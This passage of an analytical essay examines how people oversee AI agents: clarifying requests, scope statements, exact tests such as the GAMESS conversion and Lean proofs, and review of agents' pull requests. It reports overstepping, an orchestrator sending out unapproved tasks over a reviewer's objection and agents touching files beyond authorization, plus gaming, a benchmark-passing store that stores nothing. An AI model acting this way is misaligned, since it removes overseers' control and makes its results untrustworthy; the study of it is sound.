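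Asking about an ambiguous request may not settle it, because the answer can be ambiguous too. In one episode, an agent asked at the right time whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The reply was to redo "the changes related to the author, etc.", which didn't answer the question. The orchestrator took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved them, but within two minutes the orchestrator had edited the tasks and sent them out without asking again. Abdo and Brom later had the replacement reversed.

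The audit can't show that the process prevented anything, because it had no comparison case without the process. The audit's subjects also designed it, and much of the evidence consists of logs the agent wrote about itself. The figure episode is better supported than most of the audit because a full transcript survives.

Before running a comparison, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT* about the plans that coding agents write. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One plan overlooked a network constraint that appeared only deep in another team's wiki, and one practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

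The tool Waypoint makes the agent list its assumptions and state what supports each one: something in the code, a named outside source, a check it will run later, or nothing. The developer can reject an assumption, comment on any passage or add a criterion for success. Any assumption the developer doesn't reject counts as accepted.

Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in Waypoint and another in the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. Developers intervened 83 times with Waypoint and 54 times without. With Waypoint, they more often corrected or added required behavior (15 times, compared with seven) and asked for tests or evidence (20, compared with six), but they made fewer requests about the plan's presentation (seven, compared with 12). One developer specified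 that deleted bookmarks should stay in the trash for 30 days and that the screen should show how many days remained.

Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans with no human help. They followed 31 of the 33 assessable commitments that developers had added in Waypoint, and 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because six of the seven commitments that agents dropped in the ordinary mode concerned testing, final checks or delivery in stages, and the two sets of commitments differed in size and kind.

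Two results count against heavy plan review. First, all 32 implementations passed every test of the required behavior, but so did 16 that the agents produced without a plan. However, the tickets were clearly written and left little to misread, and the tests did not cover everything. One implementation in the ordinary mode passed them all without the planned web and mobile changes. Second, developers were more willing to let the agent proceed after using Waypoint, but they scored no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. Felder and colleagues argue that people need to understand the terms of a proposal, not the whole code base. That is reasonable, but one of the three quiz questions was about the plan the developer had accepted.

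This step could become a bottleneck because of the time it takes. At 18 minutes per plan, a developer who did nothing else could authorize about 27 plans in an eight-hour day, compared with about 58 at 8.2 minutes. Someone who reviewed one plan while the agent revised another could do better, since both averages include the agent's revision time. The agent took 21.7 minutes on average to implement a Waypoint plan, so little more than one agent working continuously would fully occupy one careful reviewer.

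### Saying what is out of bounds

A request can be clear about the task but not about how far the agent should go. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy up a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production passwords. "Tidy up" could mean removing only the obvious junk, or it could mean removing everything that looks unused, which would delete the passwords.

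Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested how much a statement of scope helps in such cases. They wrote 76 harmless tasks, each in two versions that were identical except for a block stating what the user had and had not authorized. They counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something or read sensitive files outside its authorization. Claude Code running on the model GLM-4.6 was never overeager with the block, but was overeager in 13 of the 76 tasks (17.1%) without it. For two other models, removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%.

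The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 tasks by hand and describe the result as an upper limit for cases that are sensitive to wording. When they varied the wording, the files and other features at random in a larger set, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

The software around the model made a bigger difference. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent product that asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, so asking first did not obviously make it much less effective, although this excludes OpenHands runs that timed out. Since the model was the same, the difference can't come from its ability to interpret a request. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, found overeager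 behavior in about one in five harmless tasks across four agents and five models. Newer models may do better, but neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that respects a written boundary may only be matching the text, without understanding where the boundary should be. That undermines a test of the agent's judgment, but matching the text is good enough for someone using the agent, and a person can write the boundary once and reuse it. However, a written boundary can't cover a danger that its author didn't think of, and few people would think to mention an old backup file when asking for a cleanup.

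### When a misreading becomes a mathematical model

In software, a person can often spot a misread request by trying out the program. Misreadings are harder to spot in operations research, the field that uses mathematics to plan things like routes, staffing and production. *SemOPT* (2026) describes the work as a chain of three objects: a description in ordinary language, a mathematical model, and code that a solver can run. The model consists of decision variables, an objective to minimize or maximize, and constraints that any solution must satisfy. A solver is a program that searches for the best solution.

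In the delivery example, let xᵢ be 1 if the first driver takes delivery i and 0 if the second driver does, and let tᵢ be the hours that delivery i takes. There are eight deliveries and seven hours of work in total, so the two readings of "fairly" give these objectives:

Equal numbers: minimize |2 Σ xᵢ − 8|

Equal hours: minimize |2 Σ tᵢxᵢ − 7|

The best solution to each formula has a difference of zero, so the solver reports a perfect result whichever one the agent wrote. The output would not show that the dispatcher had meant the other. Formulas with outright errors can look just as convincing. *VeriSimpl* (2026) notes that a wrong formulation may closely resemble the right one while changing what the model means.

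Language models have often made such errors. *COOPA* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which about 95% of the generated code ran, but errors occurred in the earlier modeling step. Of the modeling errors sampled, 56.3% were incomplete models, 30.3% were mistakes in translating the objective or a constraint, and 13.4% were misunderstandings of the text. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 21 to 31% of failures are pure coding errors, which an error message can help an agent fix. In one especially hard test of DeepSeek-V3.2, the solver found a feasible solution for 91.1% of problems, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct. *NLData2Opt* (2026) also found that generated models compiled more often than they produced the right objective value.

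Most of these are failures of ability, because the test problems had one correct formulation. Omissions are harder to classify. *OptArgus* (2026) lists missing implicit constraints as a type of error. These are rules that the description assumes but doesn't state, and a capable agent might infer some of them. But as *TACIT* (2026) points out, an agent can't readily include a requirement that is absent from the description, however well it translates the description into a model.

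The newest and most realistic test shows much better results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OR-License*, gave eleven models 31 tasks from paid consulting projects, with the clients' original, incomplete materials. The agents could question a simulated client who knew the business but offered no mathematical help. Depending on the model, between 45% and 88% of deliveries were feasible, meaning that they met every hard requirement in every test case. The feasible solutions scored between 97% and 101% of the value of the human experts' solutions, which real clients had accepted. So the agents usually optimized well when they met all the requirements, and they fell short of the experts mostly by failing to meet them.

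The types of error differed by model. Grok 4.6 had the best overall score, and 69% of its errors concerned either the objective and preferences or the handling of uncertainty. For Claude Opus 5, 43% of errors concerned fixed constraints. Ordinary implementation errors were the largest group for only two of the eleven models.

The agents asked the client between 87% and 98% of their questions before writing any solver code. Depending on the model, 11 to 37% of these early questions led to a confirmed fix for a specific problem. Some later questions succeeded far more often, including about 71% of those one model asked when it had a complete solution that did not yet pass its own checks. The comparison is biased toward late questions because they usually arise from a specific problem, while many early ones ask about the rules. Even so, some gaps become visible only once there is a draft, and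 an agent that asks everything at the start will miss them.

The solver does not detect a wrong formulation, and doing so in *OR-License* required checking programs that experts had prepared in advance. Automatic checks can catch some omissions. One method in the survey changes the number in a constraint and tests whether the objective changes. If it doesn't, the constraint may be missing from the model. With this method, one version of Claude Opus improved from 22.6% to 31.1% correct. Such checks would not help the dispatcher's agent choose which kind of fairness to use, because both models would pass. *TACIT* observes that in a real deployment, faults in the formulation show up in the decisions it produces, so the person who notices may be a driver with a strange schedule or a planner who changes the finished plan.

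### Whether only the requester can say

It can seem that only the requester can resolve an ambiguity, since a request's meaning depends on what the requester wanted and only they know that. If so, agents will always have to ask, because no improvement in reasoning would give them access to someone else's intentions.

Records and past choices often reveal what a requester wants, so the requester isn't always the only source. If the dispatcher has balanced hours rather than deliveries in each of the last fifty schedules, an agent that reads those schedules can be nearly certain which meaning to use, and asking would only irritate. In *Position*, Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral", in which an agent starts work on wrong assumptions, the user corrects it, and new misunderstandings follow. One remedy they call for is a lasting memory of users' preferences, so that users have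 to make each correction only once. On this view, better records would remove much of the need to ask.

This objection shows that "only" is too strong, but records have weaknesses too. Fifty schedules may reflect an old van that couldn't carry more than four parcels rather than a view about fairness. Records also go out of date when preferences change. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of two coding agents that had outdated written instructions. Unless told otherwise, the agents followed the old instructions over the existing code in 90.1% of their choices. Records are also little help with a case that has never come up, such as the first day with a very long rural trip.

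The requester is also an imperfect source. The analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly adopted whatever the agent favored, and the answer about the book's figures was as unclear as the request. Even with good answers, an agent can still produce a bad result. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested coding agents with a simulated user who revealed the requirements gradually, and the success rates of the strongest models roughly halved. The remaining failures rarely came only from not asking, as the agents also introduced bugs, forgot earlier requirements and broke working code as feedback accumulated.

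So it makes more sense to ask when a question is worth the requester's time. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess about the meaning is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking pays when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose redoing a bad schedule takes two hours and answering a question takes the dispatcher five minutes. From the request alone, the agent might be 90% sure what it means, so guessing would lose 0.1 × 120 = 12 minutes on average and the agent should ask. If the past schedules raise its confidence to 98%, the average loss falls to 2.4 minutes and it should go ahead. If a wrong guess would delete the only copy of some passwords and take a 40-hour week to repair, the average loss is 24 minutes even at 99% confidence, and the agent should ask. If answers settle the matter only half the time, the benefit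 of asking is halved. In the first case, asking would then save six minutes on average and take five, which is a close call.

Better models and better records both raise p, the chance that the agent has read the request correctly, so agents should need to ask less often about low-stakes, repeated work. They will still need to ask about new situations and those where a mistake would be serious. The calculation depends on the agent's estimate of p, and an agent that doesn't notice a second reading will put p at 100% and never ask. The evidence that agents ask more on harder tasks is encouraging but doesn't show that they ask about the right things.

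The right person to ask may also be someone other than the requester. The practitioner whose plan ignored the network constraint could have answered many questions without mentioning it, because another team had that knowledge. If the drivers' contract promises equal hours, the dispatcher can explain what "fairly" meant but has no authority to choose equal numbers instead. The agent may find the answer in the contract without asking anyone, but changing that rule would require the people who signed the contract to agree.

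## Checking results against an exact test

Results are easiest to verify with an exact test, a mechanical check that settles whether a result meets a stated criterion. If the dispatcher has chosen equal hours for the two drivers, a spreadsheet can add up the hours for each driver's deliveries and show whether the totals match. Nobody has to study the schedule, and the answer is the same whether a person or an agent drew it up.

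The spreadsheet can show whether the schedule meets the criterion, but not whether equal hours is the right criterion. Someone still has to choose the criterion, though usually only once for a whole project. An exact test can take people out of routine checking because a computer can easily apply it to every result, and an agent that fails can revise its work and try again without waiting for a reviewer.

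### Converting old Fortran without reading the new code

GAMESS is a quantum chemistry program with more than a million lines of code, most of them in Fortran 77, an old version of the programming language. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (Shen, Sosonkina and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents converted twelve GAMESS files to Fortran 2008. Their 56,448 lines calculate the repulsion between electrons, a calculation that much of the program depends on. The team deliberately chose code that a careful maintainer would be most reluctant to touch.

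The new code had to reproduce the old program's energies digit for digit, so a difference in the twelfth decimal place counted as a failure. GAMESS comes with 49 standard tests whose results its users treat as canonical, and the team added two more calculations.

A test this strict works only if the agents don't change the order of the arithmetic. Computers round after each step, so in standard double precision (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The project's rules therefore prohibited reordering, even where it would have made the program faster. If reordering had been allowed, someone would have had to decide how large a difference was acceptable.

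For each file, one agent read the original and wrote the new version, a log of the changes and a small test program. It compiled the test program with the old code and saved the output, then compiled it with the new code and compared the two outputs. Next it built a complete copy of GAMESS with only that file replaced, and ran the 51 tests. A script discarded lines that normally vary, such as times and machine names, and compared the rest. Any difference in the chemistry blocked the merge. A second agent tested the file independently, and a third checked its style. Each file also had to pass the maintainers' automatic tests, which allow small deviations.

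None of the 612 runs in the final check (51 tests for each of twelve files) showed a chemistry-relevant difference. The runs repeated the same 51 calculations on twelve versions of the program, so they tested fewer cases than 612 different calculations would have. The program also passed with all twelve new files in place at once.

The final check took seven and a half hours, and nobody read the 55,916 lines of new code. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would have taken one person about 280 hours, or seven working weeks.

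Shen and colleagues list what agents did and what people kept for themselves. The table shows the two lists side by side, but items in the same row are not related.

| Delegated to agents | Kept by people |
|---|---|
| Reading and understanding the old code | Approving commands with side effects |
| Writing the Fortran 2008 code | Maintaining the build scripts and baselines |
| Writing test programs and choosing edge cases | Merging branches |
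| Recording the old code's reference output | Judging whether results were acceptable |
| Documenting changes, postponed work and known issues | Reconciling build settings |
| Running style checks | Approving pull requests |
| Running the full set of tests | |
| Tracing a fault to its source | |
| Writing new rules after a fault | |

People kept some of these decisions because the rules reserved them. Agents could not approve or merge a change, and every merge needed two human approvals, which has more to do with accepting risk than with checking digits. It is less clear why people kept control of the build settings, because the study didn't test whether agents could have managed them. Agents may have lacked the ability, or people may have kept the task out of custom.

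People still judged whether results were acceptable after the test had passed or failed them, because the test itself could be wrong. One fault in the checking tools caused clean runs to be reported as failures, and another broke the only test stored outside the standard folder. Shen and colleagues point out that false failures lead reviewers to discount real ones.

The converted files have not entered the production version of GAMESS, so the study shows that agents can meet this criterion on difficult code but does not yet show how the code performs in everyday use.

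### A wrong type and a missing flag

Two faults in the project show how an exact test can miss an error. The first came from old code that packs four whole numbers into a single 64-bit slot. The original programmers had declared the slot as a real number, the type for decimals, although it held whole numbers. An agent translated the declaration into its modern equivalent. The new code compiled and met every style rule, but the packed numbers came out wrong.

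The agent's own test program compared digits exactly but missed the error. The faulty code runs only when a buffer fills up during a long calculation, and the program's 10,000 short artificial trials never filled it. The first standard test, which also compared digits exactly, exposed the fault. The energy after one step was −61.29 hartrees (a unit of energy used in chemistry), where the old program gave −37.17.

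An agent then wrote a tool that put old subroutines back and recompiled the program. In five rounds it narrowed 38 subroutines to one and corrected the type. It also added a rule to check every later file for the same pattern, and applying the rule turned up two more cases in the file it had just fixed.

Six of the 55,916 lines were wrong. A reviewer who read a random tenth of the lines would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of seeing any of the six. Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognize that a faithful copy of the original was a mistake.

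The second fault was a missing compiler flag, a setting that makes whole numbers take up eight bytes by default. For three files, the agents had recorded the reference output before the project standardized this flag. They had compiled the old and new code without it, so both sides were wrong in the same way and the comparison found no difference. Suppose the correct outputs are x for the old code and y for the new, and the faulty build adds an error e to both. The check then computes

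(y + e) − (x + e) = y − x

and e drops out, however large it is. Real errors need not be simple additions, but an error that changes both outputs in the same way stays hidden. Repeating the comparison wouldn't have helped, and nor would a second agent using the same build. The fault surfaced only when the project standardized the flag. The new reference outputs then differed from the old ones in 26, 36 and 105 pairs of lines.

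The remedy is to compare results with something the same procedure did not produce. The standard tests did this, because their reference results came from a production build and nobody regenerated them for each file. The maintainers' tests used a separate set of expected values that comes with GAMESS. Shen and colleagues credit a person's cross-checking with finding the missing flag, and they recommend putting people where automated checks can miss their own errors. That seems sensible, although an agent asked to compare the build settings with those of the production version might also have found the problem.

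A fixed reference can still contain the old program's mistakes. Matching the old energies shows that the conversion did not change the results of the tested calculations, but it doesn't show that the energies are physically right. The agents found inconsistencies in the original, such as a block of memory that one routine declares with two integers and another with four, and documented them as known issues. Matching the old results is a good criterion for a conversion, but it will stop working when the team starts reordering the arithmetic for speed. People will then have to decide how large a difference to accept.

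### What Lean settled about the Riemann hypothesis

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check in this way.

The Riemann hypothesis was still open when Sumner set Claude to work on it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The Lean community certified the proof as correct a day later, which was too soon for anyone to have read its 17 million lines of Lean.

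The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof was checked. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Using several checkers guards against an error in any one of them, and two have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

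Agents helped with the checking too. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records checks that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran with Claude Code. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because Lean code can introduce new axioms, so a proof could otherwise assume what it is supposed to prove. Comparator, one of the matching tools, guards against this. It takes a separately written statement of the theorem and a list of permitted axioms, according to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages.

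People had to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and they had largely done so in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement more than a year before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory have carefully vetted the version in Mathlib. Like the published GAMESS results, the criterion came from someone other than whoever was trying to meet it.

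Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. It gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, which makes a = b = c = 0 a solution. Lean would reject any proof of it, so this mistake would come to light. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of it. For example, if a slip restricted the theorem to cases where a equals b, it would be true and fairly easy to prove.

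The same problem affects the papers that OpenAI released in October. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the accompanying code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

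For some theorems, reading the statement could become a bottleneck. The Riemann hypothesis rests on definitions that people had already checked. But when the company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the meaning of its statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but weak evidence that it is as strong as the intended theorem.

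### Proofs about ordinary software

Formal proofs can also cover programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A computer checks them, so nobody has to read them, but someone has to know what they prove.

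The criterion came from existing fuzz tests, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Converting these tests into formal specifications saved people from writing a specification for each library. It also changed the guarantee from no crash on the inputs tried to no crash on any input up to a certain size. While building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

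EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee applies only to those 239 entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of Linux running on RISC-V processors. It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions that the programmers wrote into the code), but not incorrect output, so an image library that turned every photograph green could still satisfy it. Claude also proved that one compression program follows its published standard. That proof covers more than the absence of these errors, but it requires a written standard.

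A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering the complete run of an x86 program of a common type on Linux. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. The restriction to RISC-V may therefore be temporary, but better proof tools won't remove the need to decide what the program should do.

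When agents write both the program and the criterion for checking it, a passed check can mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another team's method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% contained no formal statement of what the output should be, and only 1.9% tied the proof to a separately defined specification. The example in the method's prompt also lacked such a statement, so the model was following its instructions. The fault lies in reporting the 99.1% as a measure of correctness.

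Requiring a specification helps only if the specification is strong enough. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass. In their system, one agent writes the specification and another writes the program, and every accepted proof had to refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. Some of those failures may have causes other than weak specifications.

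Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifying and modeling the program becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but an outside example supports their view. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the model produced proofs with little human involvement, but writing the definitions those proofs relied on was harder than writing the proofs.

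### Confirming security findings without AI

An agent's report of a vulnerability needs to be confirmed, since both the espionage campaign and the university test produced false claims. A second model can review such reports, but it may believe the same false account, especially if it is another instance of the first model or sees only what the first model wrote. That would be another error shared by both sides of a comparison.

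An ordinary program can be a more independent check. It tests for an effect agreed in advance, such as a crash, in an isolated copy of the system that the testers have permission to use. The result doesn't depend on how persuasively the agent wrote its report. Suppose agents file 100 reports, 30 of which are correct, and an expert needs half an hour to assess each. If the program confirms exactly those 30, the expert avoids spending 35 hours on the other 70.

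A confirmed effect is strong evidence that something is wrong, but an unconfirmed report may still describe a real flaw that the program can't detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with a large class of these flaws. A logic bug is behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work, and it rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website can show one customer another customer's invoice without crashing.

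A program could also check for improper access to invoices once someone has written down who may see which ones. Until then, someone has to judge whether the reported behavior is a flaw. Discarding every unconfirmed report would save the most time but miss many logic bugs.

### From the test to the real world

Agents can also exploit a weak criterion. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test. But the test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated each value on request instead of storing it.

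In their notation, an evaluator E accepts a program P if it meets the requirements R under a model M of the conditions in which it will run:

E(P, R, M) = pass

Acceptance can mislead in three ways. An evaluation gap exists when P breaks R under conditions that M covers and E doesn't detect it, as when the artificial GAMESS trials missed the wrong type. A requirement gap is a difference between R and what people want. For example, the database's requirements didn't include keeping the values it received. A model gap is a difference between M and the real world, where values aren't predictable. The missing compiler flag is probably best seen as a model gap, because the build assumed in the tests differed from the real one.

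A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the other two gaps are closed in an open, changing world. People often can't state a rule until they see something break it, just as a dispatcher may have no preference until there is a schedule to look at, and nobody can list every condition that might matter. For example, Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to require that a store actually store things. Adding more reviewing agents doesn't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

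They conclude that people must keep authority over high-stakes judgments for the foreseeable future, and that human judgment and realistic testing will become the main bottlenecks. Their argument about the limits of tests is convincing, but they don't show that people are good at spotting gaps in advance. People wrote the database's incomplete requirements, and an agent might have pointed out the omission if someone had asked it to look. The better reason to involve people is that the requirements are supposed to describe what people want, so people are entitled to reject a result even if it meets every written requirement.

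Some fields need more of this judgment than others. The Riemann hypothesis has a fixed meaning and no operating conditions, so once people had agreed on the formal statement, they had little left to check. The aim of the GAMESS conversion was almost as easy to state, but the program has to run on real machines. Shen and colleagues ran their systematic tests on a desktop workstation. They had not yet extended them to the computing clusters used for large calculations or finished the longer test suites that come with GAMESS.

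## Judging results that no test can settle

Suppose an agent speeds up a program's export feature and every test passes, but the agent wrote a new function for formatting dates when the project already had one. The next engineer to fix a date bug may correct one copy and miss the other. Whether that risk is bad enough to send the change back is a matter of judgment, and people who know the code well may disagree.

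A person has to judge the result wherever nobody has written down a complete criterion. A code reviewer has to decide whether other people can maintain the code. A security engineer has to decide whether a reported flaw matters in practice, since a flaw that only an administrator can exploit may give the administrator no new power. Whoever asked for the work has to decide whether they want the result.

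### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, counts a patch (a proposed fix) as correct if it passes a set of tests. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR had four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 patches written by agents and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

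Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR scored the agents against that baseline. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

Some of these patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and better tests could have caught these failures. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human authors usually revise after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

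Newer benchmarks try to put the maintainers' judgment into writing. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Some criteria check whether an agent asked to fix a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in nearby code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so this is a vendor's benchmark. On 100 tasks with similar blocking criteria in Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the same model scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%.

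Both benchmarks use deliberately hard tasks and give partial credit, so neither score measures the share of everyday changes a maintainer would merge. But on 80 of Pigott's tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs, so strong agents often fall short on difficult work.

Experts can therefore turn much of their judgment into a mechanical check, but doing so takes 40 hours per task, far longer than reviewing one change. That effort makes sense for a benchmark that people will run thousands of times. An ordinary project has time only for general rules, such as "look for an existing function before writing a new one".

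### Why judging costs more than producing

When code was slow to write, a long and well-explained patch was evidence that somebody had thought about the change. An agent can now produce the patch, the explanation and the tests with little effort, so a reviewer can't tell from the polish whether anyone understood the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the missing reasons, checks and ownership that reviewers have to make up for.

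If assessing one submission takes time k and a share p of submissions is worth accepting, reviewers spend k/p on each acceptable result. When a review takes 45 minutes and 30 out of 100 submissions are good, each good one takes 2.5 hours of reviewing. If another 200 submissions arrive and none of them is good, p falls to 10% and each good one takes 7.5 hours, even though each review still takes 45 minutes. An exact test avoids this problem because k is close to zero.

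Reviewers may also want to spend longer on agents' work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matching questions about human-written and AI-written code. For AI-written changes, 61.1% wanted more evidence, and 43.9% would block approval while still uncertain, compared with 19.4% for human-written code. They gave tests less weight for AI-written code, and 55.2% said working through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written code.

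These are statements of intent, and behavior may differ. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers judged code revisions labeled as human or AI work. The labels had no detectable effect on which revisions the developers accepted, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. People who want to be stricter with AI-written code may therefore fail to be, especially when the code is hard to read.

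Some projects have responded by making submitters do more of the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a survey of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, which found that 118 had a policy on AI contributions. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI help and 74% required a human to be involved. Such defenses may hurt newcomers. The paper also cites a study of 294 repositories, which found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

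### What happens to agents' pull requests

When projects accept agents' changes, they merge them quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time from opening to merging than people's in every month it studied. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the same in every quarter, although the overall difference was negligible.

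This can be true even though Chen and Stratton found that approvals slowed down after firms adopted agents. A full queue delays everyone's changes, so comparing agents with people in the same queue doesn't show how much longer both are waiting than before. Time to merge also excludes pull requests that nobody merged.

Projects merge a somewhat smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) puts the rate at 76.8% of 31,268 closed pull requests from agents and 82.8% of 6,135 from people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a much wider gap, 41% for agents and 80% for people, in five repositories where almost all the agents' work came from Devin. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of people's, and projects merged nearly all the approved ones from both groups.

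The rest of the gap came from people merging their own work without approval. In Airbyte, one of the repositories, other people approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, but the project merged 152 because people could merge their own. Other people approved 72 of the 169 agent pull requests, a far higher share, but the project merged only 71. A merge rate therefore partly measures who has permission to merge.

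Rejection is also weak evidence of bad code. Studies summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or the build or tests failed. Most rejected pull requests closed without a comment on any line of code.

The share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, compared with about 14% for people's, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. But agents do much of this reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that among reviewed pull requests from agents, 57.6% had comments only from agents and 8.1% only from people. About a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent. Some maintainers read code without commenting, so these figures probably understate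 how much attention people pay.

The evidence on defects is mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that a verified fix followed 4.5% of merged agent pull requests within 30 days, and the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same repositories. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects reverted changes by Codex within 90 days about half as often as changes by people, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often. Three other agents did not differ detectably from people. An average across agents hides these differences, which may partly reflect the kinds of work each product received.

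Poor structure takes longer to cause trouble. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran a code-quality scanner on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems were "code smells", signs that code will be hard to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for the problem of the second date function. They turned each function into a vector v, a list of numbers arranged so that functions with similar purposes point in similar directions. A pull request's redundancy score is the closest match between any new function f and any existing function g:

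score = max over f and g of cos(v(f), v(g))

In 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, the average redundancy score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. In a wider set of projects, reviewers' comments were less often angry or disgusted when the work came from agents than when it came from people. Huang and colleagues infer that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant. The redundancy result is a good reason for other projects to check for duplicated code. The inference about vigilance is weak, because people may have less reason to get angry with software and a polite reviewer can still be thorough.

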